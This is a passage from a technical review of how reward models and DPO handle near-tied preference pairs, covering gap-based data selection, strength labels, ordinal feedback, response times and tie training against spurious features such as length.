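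In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate the effect of gap size from such complications. They ranked pairs by the gap in scores from an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treated as true. Pairs with larger gaps worked better for training reward models, for DPO, and for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Training on the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute. The advantage was greatest for smaller models and persisted when the gap estimates were noisy.

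Large-gap pairs may also have the advantage of better winners. On a scale from 1 to 10, a gap of 6 requires a winner that scores at least 7, whereas a gap of 0.5 is possible between two poor responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the winner matters most in DPO. A filter that keeps large gaps may therefore work partly by keeping better winners. Comparing large-gap and small-gap pairs whose winners have the same score would separate the two effects.

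### Seeking out small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, treat the strong pull of small-gap pairs as a reason to prefer them. They argue that a model learns most from a label when it is unsure, because the pull is strong and the outcome is hard to predict. They measured each gap with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through preference training, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table shows how often the resulting 2-billion-parameter reward models ranked responses correctly on RewardBench.

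| Dataset | Random 10% | Lowest-gap 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 71.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 73.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Training on the lowest-gap pairs worked better than training on random pairs for every dataset, but it beat training on the full dataset only for SHP. With DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, the lowest-gap pairs gave length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than random pairs did. With 805 test prompts, any one of these four differences could be due to chance, though all four favored the lowest-gap pairs.

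The selected pairs also had longer responses than average. To see whether length explained the result, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs. It scored 73.0%, so length could account for a little over a quarter of the gain over random selection.

However, the selected pairs were probably not near-ties. The theoretical argument assumes that gaps are zero or above, but the selection ranks negative gaps below zero. If at least a tenth of the pairs have negative gaps, the lowest tenth contains only pairs where the measuring model scored the labelled loser higher. That seems likely, since a quarter of the pairs in Wang and colleagues' study had negative gaps even after the models had trained on their labels.

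Such pairs are valuable if the labels are right and the measuring model is wrong. The good results suggest that most of the labels were right, but perhaps not at the very bottom of the ranking. On SHP, training on the lowest 5% gave 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. Some of that drop must come from having half as many pairs, but it is impossible to say how much comes from wrong labels without a random 5% for comparison.

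*MARS* (Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon, 2026) does concentrate on pairs with a gap near zero. Before each round of training, it measures the reward model's current gap g on every pair, then generates paraphrases of the two responses. Pairs with a small gap in either direction get more paraphrases, in proportion to e^(−τ|g|), where τ controls how sharply the number falls as the gap grows. If τ is 1 and the model has learned the true gaps in the example of 1,000 pairs, 74% of the paraphrases go to the 300 near-ties.

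The method pairs paraphrases of the winner with paraphrases of the loser, and every new pair keeps the original label. With three paraphrases of each response, plus the originals, one pair becomes 16. If the original label was random, all 16 pairs share that one random label.

The mathematical case for *MARS* is based on the curvature of the loss, σ(g)σ(−g), where g is the gap. The curvature measures how much information a label provides about the gap, and equals 0.25 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.10 at a gap of 2. It is the same whichever response is labeled as better, so it applies equally to right and wrong labels. The full calculation also multiplies the curvature by how much the two responses differ in the features the model uses, so two almost identical responses give the model little information, however small their gap.

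In tests with DeBERTa-v3-base, a small reward model, the method gave higher accuracy than spreading the same number of paraphrases evenly. Language models of about 1 billion parameters trained with the resulting scores won 51% to 58% of comparisons against models trained with evenly spread paraphrases. On HH-RLHF, where Wang and colleagues found that labels near zero were hardly better than chance, they won only 51% and 52%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept all the clear pairs, so their result doesn't show that near-ties could replace the clear ones.

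### Changing the loss for small gaps

A third group kept small-gap pairs but stopped using them as comparisons. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in each pair using the scores that language models gave the responses when UltraFeedback was created. They first trained Llama 3 8B with DPO separately on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap ranges, and performance fell as the gap became smaller.

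DPO may lower the probability of both responses when the two are similar. Its loss depends only on how much the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's. Halving the winner's probability and cutting the loser's to an eighth gives the same loss as doubling the winner's and halving the loser's, although in the first case the model has become less likely to produce either response. Similar responses share many words, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

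MixDPO uses DPO on pairs with larger gaps, then trains the model to imitate the winner in the remaining pairs through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This second step raises the probability of each word of the winner and does not use the loser. A wrong label also does less harm in this step. If both egg responses are good, the model can safely imitate either one. If both recommend thirty seconds, imitation teaches the mistake, whereas a tie label would not.

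MixDPO set aside 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs and trained the model to imitate their winners. This gave a higher length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 than discarding those pairs or continuing with DPO on them. For Llama 3 8B, MixDPO scored 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO and 8.9% for the method of Gao and colleagues. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, it scored 16.6%, below plain DPO's 20.4%.

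The benefit disappeared when imitation covered more of the data. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 6.5% when about a quarter to a third of the pairs were used for imitation, and 3.8%, roughly where the model had started, when about half were. Many pairs with modest gaps were therefore worth learning from as comparisons. Pang and colleagues chose their threshold on the same benchmark they used for their main result, so the reported gain is probably somewhat overstated.

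### How far the studies conflict

| Study | What measured the gap | Which pairs counted as difficult | What worked best for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on the same pairs | Gap near or below zero | Reversing or softening labels |
| Lin and colleagues | One reward model trained on the same pairs | Gap near zero in either direction | Removal |
| Gao and colleagues | DPO models trained on the other half of the data | Gap furthest below zero | Removal |
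| Wibisono and colleagues | An oracle reward model | Small gap | Removal |
| Qi and colleagues | A separate model with preference training | Gap furthest below zero | Training on them alone |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The reward model in training | Gap near zero in either direction | Adding paraphrases |
| Pang and colleagues | Scores from language models | Scores close together | Imitating the winner |

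Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure the "gap" between responses in different ways, which pick out different pairs. People didn't say how close the responses were in any of the seven studies. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, found that gaps from a reward model and gaps implied by DPO often contradict each other on the same data, and proposed a measure that combines them. This can happen with the arithmetic pair, where a good reward model would produce a large gap but a language model that can't add might produce none.

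Label accuracy explains more. In HH-RLHF, labels on small-gap pairs were close to random or worse, and removing or correcting them helped. Qi and colleagues got good results from pairs whose labels were apparently mostly right, and imitation depends less on which response is labeled the winner. A small gap in a trained model can mean that the responses are equally good, which calls for a tie label; that the label is wrong, which calls for a new one; or that the model cannot yet detect a real difference, which perhaps calls for a larger model.

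Model size explains these results less well. Gao's and Wibisono's groups both found that small models benefit most from easy pairs. But Qi and colleagues got better results from training a reward model with only 2 billion parameters on the hardest tenth of pairs than on random pairs, and *MARS* worked with an even smaller reward model.

The evidence still conflicts on whether to remove hard pairs. Gao's and Qi's groups both measured gaps with DPO models, but Gao's group removed hard pairs and Qi's group kept them. Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches using 10% of UltraFeedback for each. Their own selection scored 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a random selection scored 17.5%, and the easy pairs scored 16.7%. The 10% limit puts the easy pairs at a disadvantage, since Gao and colleagues kept at least half the data and reported that keeping too little hurts performance. Lin and colleagues also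 saw performance fall when they kept less than about half.

The measuring models also had different training data. Gao's had been trained on the rest of the same dataset, so a very low gap meant that a label contradicted the others or was too hard to learn. Qi's had been trained on other data, so a low gap could mark a preference that was absent from the model's training data but consistent in the new dataset. Applying both measurements to one dataset and keeping half of the pairs each time would show whether this explains the difference in results.

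The best evidence on pairs that people themselves find close still comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose reward model improved slightly when they included hesitant labels. This suggests that human near-ties are weakly informative for a reward model rather than harmful, as long as the labeling errors have no pattern. Two of the selection studies offer a partial check for a pattern involving length. Gao and colleagues found no clear change in the length difference between winner and loser as pairs became more difficult. In Skywork, losers averaged 280 tokens longer than winners, and 308 tokens longer among the pairs that Qi and colleagues selected. Neither result suggests that small-gap labels favor long responses. However, the labels in Skywork and UltraFeedback come from automated scoring, so they can't show what human annotators do when they have no preference.

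## Does it help to record how much better a response is?

Developers can ask annotators how close two responses are instead of inferring it from a model's scores. Many labelling forms collect a strength label, such as "slightly better" or "much better", along with the choice. Using these labels, whether they came from people or GPT-4, usually raised a reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The gain depends partly on the training loss, because "slightly better" can be used as a minimum gap between the two responses' scores, a target for that gap, or a small weight on the comparison.

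### From a grade to a loss

With g for the learned gap, the plain Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(g). A loss margin, m, increases the gap that the winner needs:

loss = −log σ(g − m)

The developer sets a larger margin for a stronger preference. Alternatively, the strength label can serve as a weight, so that a strong preference counts as several ordinary ones:

loss = −m log σ(g)

A soft target replaces the certainty that the winner is better with a probability, t, between 0.5 and 1:

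loss = −t log σ(g) − (1 − t) log σ(−g)

Ordinal feedback gives each rating option on the form its own target. For example, "better" might have a target of 1, "slightly better" 0.75 and "tied" 0.5.

Suppose an annotator rates the peeling tip slightly better than the fuller instruction, and a ten-minute recipe much better than a thirty-second one. The reward model currently predicts a gap of 1 for both pairs. The table shows the loss for each pair and how strongly a training step pulls the gap upwards.

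| Training loss | Near-tie, loss | Near-tie, pull | Clear pair, loss | Clear pair, pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Soft target of 0.75 or 1 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Only the soft target limits the gap on the near-tie. Its loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, and if the gap reaches 2, training pulls it back down with a strength of 0.13. The other losses keep falling as the gap widens. A margin of 1 on a "slightly better" pair therefore sets a rough minimum for the gap but no maximum.

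Rao and Kupper's model explains why, because the margin acts as its threshold of perception. The margin loss therefore treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". A stricter loss would use the probability that the perceived difference falls between two cut-offs. With cut-offs at 0 and 2, an annotator is most likely to answer "slightly better" when the true gap is 1, and less likely when it is larger.

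The losses differ most in how they treat the weakest preferences. A margin of zero counts such a preference as an ordinary win, while a weight of zero removes it from training. A target of 0.5 counts it as a tie, so if the two responses' scores differ by 1, the loss pushes that gap towards zero with a gradient of size 0.23.

### Margins in Llama 2

*Llama 2* reports an early large-scale test of loss margins. Meta's annotators chose a response and then graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The developers tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often reward models agreed with the annotator's choice on new pairs.

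| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Helpfulness, small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Helpfulness, large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Final helpfulness model | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
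| Final safety model, on safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

Margins raised overall accuracy by half a point at most, and the improvement was greatest on the clearest pairs. On pairs given the weakest grade, the models did only slightly better than chance, with or without margins. They may not have been able to do much better. If annotators split 55 to 45 on such pairs, even a model that always picked the more popular response would match only 55% of their choices.

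The margins also split responses into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, and larger margins made the split sharper. A loss that sets minimum gaps between scores but no maximum could easily produce this split. The developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the scores. Meta removed the margin when it trained Llama 3, after finding that its benefit shrank as the dataset grew.

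The effects were similarly small when GPT-4 did the grading. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade pairs from HH-RLHF on a four-level scale like Meta's. Using the grades as margins raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH-RLHF test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had graded. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) compared margins from GPT-4's scores with a single constant margin and found little difference in how well the models ranked answers.

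### Weights in HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) compared plain, margin and weighted losses on the same human labels. Annotators graded each preference as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which became a margin or weight of 1, 2 or 3. NVIDIA left out an option for equally good responses to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder for differences.

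Annotators who found two responses tied in every other respect had to prefer the shorter one. If they followed this rule, the reward model was trained on the closest pairs to favor short answers. The guidelines would then have introduced length as a spurious feature.

The order of the responses may also have influenced weak preferences. According to the published percentages, the second response won about 56% of the pairs with a slight overall preference and 52% of those with a stronger one. The team notes that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. But that should have affected strong preferences at least as much, so the pattern looks more like a habit among annotators of choosing the second response, mainly when quality doesn't decide the choice.

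The table gives the reward models' scores on RewardBench. Some models started from a general language model, and others from one already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength scored about one point higher on RewardBench than the plain loss from both starting points, while margins gave little or no benefit. Some of the difference could be due to chance, because the team also used RewardBench to pick the best of several learning rates and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) for each score. From the general language model, weighting raised the score on difficult chat comparisons from 80.3 to 83.5 but lowered the score on reasoning from 97.9 to 96.0.

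Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue that margins penalise predictions that are already correct. In the worked example, the margin loss on the clear pair is 2.13 even though the model ranks it correctly. Weights concentrate the penalty on serious mistakes. If the model predicts a gap of −3 for a pair that people called "much better", the weighted loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. The pulls differ more, at 2.86 for the weighted loss and just under 1 for the margin loss, because a margin can never raise the pull above 1. Weighting also gives less influence to slight preferences, where labelling errors are more common.

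Neither margins nor weights made a detectable difference when the team used the same three losses in DPO. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores were 40.4% for the plain loss, 41.1% with margins and 41.0% with weights, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The study also provides little evidence about the closest pairs, because the team averaged the annotators' scores for each pair and removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero.

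### Ordinal feedback

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, kept ties and gave them a target of 0.5. Their method assumes that the targets for a pair average out to the share of people who would prefer the first response. Suppose 80% of people would choose the peeling tip. In a forced choice, 80% of the targets are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.8. With a tie option, 60% of annotators might choose the tip and 40% declare a tie, which also averages 0.8. With enough data, both formats therefore lead to the same reward model.

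The tie option helps when data is limited because the targets vary less from one annotator to the next. In this example, their variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06. The reduction can be much larger for near-ties, such as a comparison where 52.5% of people would choose the tip if forced to pick. In the best case, 95% of annotators declare a tie and the other 5% all choose the tip. The variance then falls from 0.25 to 0.012, which makes one answer as informative as 21 forced choices. If half declare a tie and the other half split 55 to 45, the variance only halves.

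#### More levels

To test the method, Liu, Pan and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model in place of the annotators. They converted its score gaps into probabilities and generated labels with two, three or five levels. They then trained smaller reward models on each kind of label, with five runs for each. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
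|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option, and the "slightly better" levels contributed at most one more point. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all differences were less than one point.

Graded labels would probably help less with human annotators than they did in the simulation. When the large model gave a response an 80% chance of being better, a simulated annotator in a forced choice picked the other response 20% of the time. With a tie option, the annotator either chose the favored response or declared a tie, which removed every wrong winner from the data. Human annotators sometimes choose the worse response even when they can declare a tie.

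#### The share of ties

A second experiment kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
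| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Only a 25% share of ties raised all four averages, although Llama's gain of 0.1 points on RewardBench is far smaller than the variation between runs. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, every share from 25% to 75% helped. The total number of training pairs was fixed, so the ties replaced clear pairs. At 75%, only 8,192 clear pairs remained, yet both models ranked the held-out pairs at least as well as models trained on four times as many clear pairs.

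Training on ties alone failed. The models learned to give both responses in every pair almost the same score, because ties contain no information about which is better.

### Strength from a model's own scores

Some developers estimate the strength of a preference without asking anyone to grade it. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the average gap μ from their ten reward models either as a margin or to set a soft target of σ(μ). The pair about running routines gets a target of 0.501, which is practically a tie. In another pair, a user asks how to study for a test, and the response labelled as better says only that this is a tough question. The average gap is −5.86, so the target is 0.003 and training effectively reverses the label.

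Qin and colleagues propose a method that needs no strength labels. It uses the average gap in each training batch as a margin, but applies it only to pairs with a gap below that average. In the earlier example of 300 near-ties with a gap of 0.1 and 700 clear pairs with a gap of 2, the average is 1.43. The margin raises the pull on a near-tie from 0.48 to 0.79, while the pull on a clear pair stays at 0.12. This is the opposite of what a strength label does, since it requires more separation for the pairs that the model scores closest together. If the responses in those pairs really are almost equal, the method exaggerates the difference.

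### Comparing two preferences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator would see the near-tied egg responses beside the pair with the thirty-second recipe, and say which pair has the larger difference in quality. The gap on the weaker pair then serves as the margin for the stronger one:

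loss = −log σ(g(stronger) − g(weaker))

Each training step treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed number, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. If the gaps are 2 and 0.1, the step widens the clear pair's gap with a strength of 0.13 and does not directly change the near-tie's gap.

Pairing preferences at random gives near-ties little influence, even though nobody has graded them. In the standard setup, each preference appears in about four comparisons. A preference stronger than only 5% of the others would be the stronger one in about 0.2 of those comparisons on average, while a preference stronger than 95% would be the stronger one in 3.8.

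In the most realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared preferences drawn from 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The alternatives used differences between the dataset's existing scores as margins or weights. The table shows each model's accuracy on new pairs and how often a separate reward model scored its responses higher than those of plain DPO.

| Training method | Accuracy | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
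| Plain DPO | 62.8% | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Margins from scores | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Weights from scores | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| Comparisons between preferences | 63.0% | 62.2% |

Weights gave the best ranking accuracy but barely improved the responses, while margins from scores improved the responses and slightly reduced accuracy. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to which use of strength is best. Comparing preferences gave the highest win rate, but its lead was smaller on AlpacaEval 2. After adjusting for length, it scored 11.1% there and margins from scores scored 10.4%, which is well within the uncertainty.

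A variant that gave weak preferences as many comparisons as strong ones raised accuracy on the full dataset from 71.2% to 80.0%. Accuracy rose slightly further when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength comparisons with random ones, so most of the gain probably came from how the method sampled the pairs rather than from information about strength.

These experiments used no human annotators, so it is unclear how reliably people can compare preferences on different topics. The method also creates new near-ties when two preferences are similar in strength. GPT-4.1 labeled 7.9% of comparisons as ties, and the developers discarded them.

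### Response times

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, looked for strength in data that labelling systems can record automatically, such as how long an annotator takes to choose. People tend to take longer over close choices, but some annotators are slower in general. *ResponseRank* therefore sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps. For two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, the first of which was faster, the probability of this order is

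P = e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

The loss is −log P. Each 1 in the formula represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, placed at the bottom of the list. This comparison rewards the model for ranking both labelled winners above their losers. With only one real comparison, the loss becomes the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose the learned gaps are 2 for the thirty-second recipe and 0.1 for the near-tie. If an annotator decides on the recipe faster, the loss is 0.90. If the annotator decides on the near-tie faster, the loss is 2.28, and training brings the two gaps closer together. The method uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't require a conversion between gaps and seconds.

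In simulations with artificial response times, *ResponseRank* matched the plain loss with 61% to 83% of the data. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, the times did not help and the resulting reward models performed poorly. MultiPref's annotators also had to grade and justify their choices, so the recorded times may have reflected typing more than hesitation, and a simpler annotation form might give a better signal.

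### Where annotators draw the line

On a strength scale, each annotator has to decide how large a difference must be before "tied" becomes "slightly better" and "slightly better" becomes "better", and annotators may set these thresholds differently. If the loss is weighted by strength, someone who rates every preference "much better" has three times the influence of someone who rates every preference "slightly better".

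Annotators disagreed considerably in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The raw grades had a kappa of 0.489, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa rose to 0.878 after the team applied the same filter as for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and removed the pairs that averaged to zero, mostly because these steps removed disagreement. But the filtering also improved the reward model. Putting back the pairs whose grades differed too widely lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7.

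Grades can also reflect the annotator's confidence instead of the size of the difference. Meta's lowest grade combines the two, since it covers both "negligibly better" and "unsure". A layperson may be unsure about the two drug-dose answers even though one is much better. A target of 0.5 would then train the reward model to score the answers equally, while a margin of zero would at least train it to prefer the annotator's choice.

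Better guidelines could give every annotator the same thresholds for labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* used "slightly better" for pairs that did not differ in correctness or in how well they followed instructions, and "much better" when only one response was correct. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. They tested their method only on labels generated by a reward model, so it is unknown whether people can apply this rule.

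The two guidelines can also conflict. Suppose two egg responses are identical except that one has a misspelled word. Nearly everyone would choose the clean copy, so it would get the top grade under the 75% rule, but it is only slightly better under NVIDIA's guidelines. Bradley–Terry also gives a large gap, 4.6 if 99% of people choose the clean copy. That gap is too large if a strength label is supposed to measure how much the difference matters.

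Developers can also correct for personal thresholds after collecting the labels, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their confidence cut-offs. They could set the soft targets in a similar way, by asking other annotators to judge a sample of pairs at each grade and recording how often they agree. The results in *Llama 2* suggest that a target of 0.75 for "slightly better" may be too high, because the final helpfulness model matched only 60.9% of those labels, though model error accounts for some of the shortfall.

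*ResponseRank* avoids comparing different people's thresholds by ranking preference strength only within each annotator's labels. In its simulations, this worked better than pooling everyone's response times. But with MultiPref's human grades of "slight" and "clear", accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Ranking within annotators also can't separate confidence from the size of the difference, because an annotator may use "slight" for both low confidence and a small difference.

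The largest gain on MultiPref came from using annotator agreement, which can be measured without a strength scale. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how much each pair's four annotators agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 points, and the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match one trained with the plain loss. This method requires several judgments of every pair, and an even split could still reflect either indifference or firm disagreement.

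## Can training on ties make a model generalise better?

Suppose annotators call two egg responses equally good even though one is twice as long. Their tie label is evidence that length alone doesn't make a response better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use pairs like this to correct models that rely on spurious features. Their method, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses to the ordinary preference data and labels them so that each response wins equally often. The developer can toss a coin to choose the winner of each tied pair, or include the pair twice with opposite winners. The loss function stays the same.

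### Why correct labels are not enough

Imagine a reward model that can use only two facts about a pair: which response seems better in quality, as far as the model can detect it, and which is longer. The gap between the two scores is

g = a·q + b·ℓ

Here q is 1 if response A seems better to the model and −1 if B does, and ℓ is 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. Every label in the training data is correct. The label agrees with q in 80% of pairs and with ℓ in 90%, and the errors of q and ℓ are independent.

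The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest at a = log(80/20) = 1.39 and b = log(90/10) = 2.20. These weights depend only on the two percentages, so more pairs of the same kind won't change them. Because b is larger, the model scores the longer response higher whenever length and apparent quality conflict. It is right 90% of the time on data like the training set. If users later ask questions for which the longer response is better only 10% of the time, its accuracy falls to 10%.

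Moya and colleagues derive the learned weights for any number of features, using an approximation that holds while the gaps are small. Let m_q and m_ℓ be the average amounts by which winners exceed losers in quality and length. Let V_q and V_ℓ be the average squared differences, and C the average product of the two differences. With two features, their result becomes

weight on length ≈ (2/β) × (V_q·m_ℓ − C·m_q) / (V_q·V_ℓ − C²)

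Length can gain weight in two ways. If winners are longer on average, m_ℓ is positive, and the weight on length starts to grow at the first training step. Moya and colleagues call this mean bias. Even if winners and losers are equally long on average, length can gain weight through its correlation with real quality, C. In that case, a positive correlation produces a penalty on length.

The two terms can also cancel, since under the theorem the weight on spurious features is only "generically" nonzero. This happens when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward that guides their choices is a weighted sum of qualities that the model being trained can measure exactly. With enough data, the best weight on length is then zero, however strongly length correlates with quality. In the example, length gets weight because it helps predict the winner when the model misjudges quality.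 Real models often do this, so the problem is realistic, but it doesn't follow from correlation alone.

Moya and colleagues divide the loss in performance after deployment into an estimation error, which is due to chance and shrinks as the training set grows, and an error caused by the change in conditions, which doesn't shrink. In one test, they increased a linear model's training set from 200 to 50,000 pairs, and its accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed levelled off just below that of random guessing.

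### What a balanced tie does

Now add a tie between two responses of equal quality, one longer than the other. Quality cancels out, so the gap between their scores is simply b. With balanced labels, the average loss is the same as when Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip:

loss = −½ log σ(b) − ½ log σ(−b)

At b = 2.20 this loss is 1.20, well above its minimum at b = 0. A label favouring the longer response pushes b up with a strength of only 0.10, because the model already assigned that result a high probability. Since a label favouring the shorter one pushes b down with a strength of 0.90, the average push is 0.40 downwards. This push weakens as b shrinks and disappears at b = 0, so ties alone can't make the model penalise length.

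Tie training differs from that earlier method in its choice of pairs, which should match in quality and differ in spurious features.

The table gives the weights that minimise the example's combined loss at increasing shares of balanced ties. The last two columns give accuracy when length agrees with the correct label in 90% of pairs, as in training, and when it agrees in 10%.

| Share of ties | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Accuracy, as in training | Accuracy, reversed |
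|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.20 | 1.69 | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.08 | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.17 | 0.68 | 80% | 80% |

With 10% ties, the weight on length falls by almost a quarter, but the model still ranks every pair the same way. At about 28% ties, the weight on quality exceeds the weight on length. The model then loses 10 points of accuracy under training conditions, because it no longer relies on length, which was a useful cue there.

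Ties with a larger spurious contrast work faster. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, V the average squared spurious difference in those pairs, and T the same quantity in the ties. Under simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues prove that tie training multiplies the spurious weights by at most

αV / (αV + (1 − α)T)

With 30% ties, this factor is 0.70 if T equals V and 0.32 if T is five times V. Linear models trained with the larger contrast matched the formula closely.

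### Neural networks and hotels

Because a neural network doesn't receive quality and length as separate inputs, Moya and colleagues mixed real and spurious features by passing them through a fixed random network, then trained a reward model on the result. Without ties, accuracy on pairs with reversed correlations stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, though the advantage appeared only with larger training sets.

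The network still used the spurious features after training on ties. Its accuracy was about 45 points higher when those features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it, compared with a gap of 70 points without ties. The 45-point gap is hard to reconcile with 70% accuracy on reversed pairs, because it means accuracy on conflicting pairs was at most about 55%. The gap and the 70% figure probably come from different test conditions.

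In the test with a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters, read descriptions of two invented hotels and chose one. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including the street number, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, had no effect on quality but nearly always pointed to the better hotel in the 5,000 training pairs.

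Moya and colleagues then added ties until they made up 30% of the training set. In an informative tie, the two hotels were almost equally good, but one had the most attractive value for every irrelevant detail and the other had the least attractive. In an uninformative tie, the irrelevant details varied in line with the small difference in quality, so they also differed little.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
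|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie added the same number of training pairs, so the extra data doesn't explain the advantage of informative ties. But the kind of tie mattered mainly when the correlation was reversed. With the correlation removed, informative ties scored only one point higher, a difference that could be due to chance with 2,000 test pairs. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should score about the same in all three columns, so the spread from 83% to 92% suggests that this one still used them. The 74.0% figure also looks slightly too low, since the model scored 74.5% when the first hotel was better and 77.8% when the second was.

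In a separate experiment with five runs at each setting, training data with 10% ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 11.4 points, about half the 22.3-point gain from 50% ties.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie can correct a model only if the model scores one response higher than the other. Suppose a reward model gives equal bonuses for length and for bullet points. It gives a long plain response the same score as a short one with bullet points, so training on a tie between them corrects neither bonus, even though the responses differ in both spurious features. If the developer labels that tie by coin toss, the label only adds noise.

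Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build a selection method on this observation. For a tie with a learned gap of m, the average push towards zero has a strength of ½ tanh(m/2). This is 0 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at 0.5 and 0.38 at 2, and it never exceeds 0.5. Their rule has four steps:

1. Train a model on the ordinary preference pairs.
2. Measure its gap on every candidate tie.
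3. Keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

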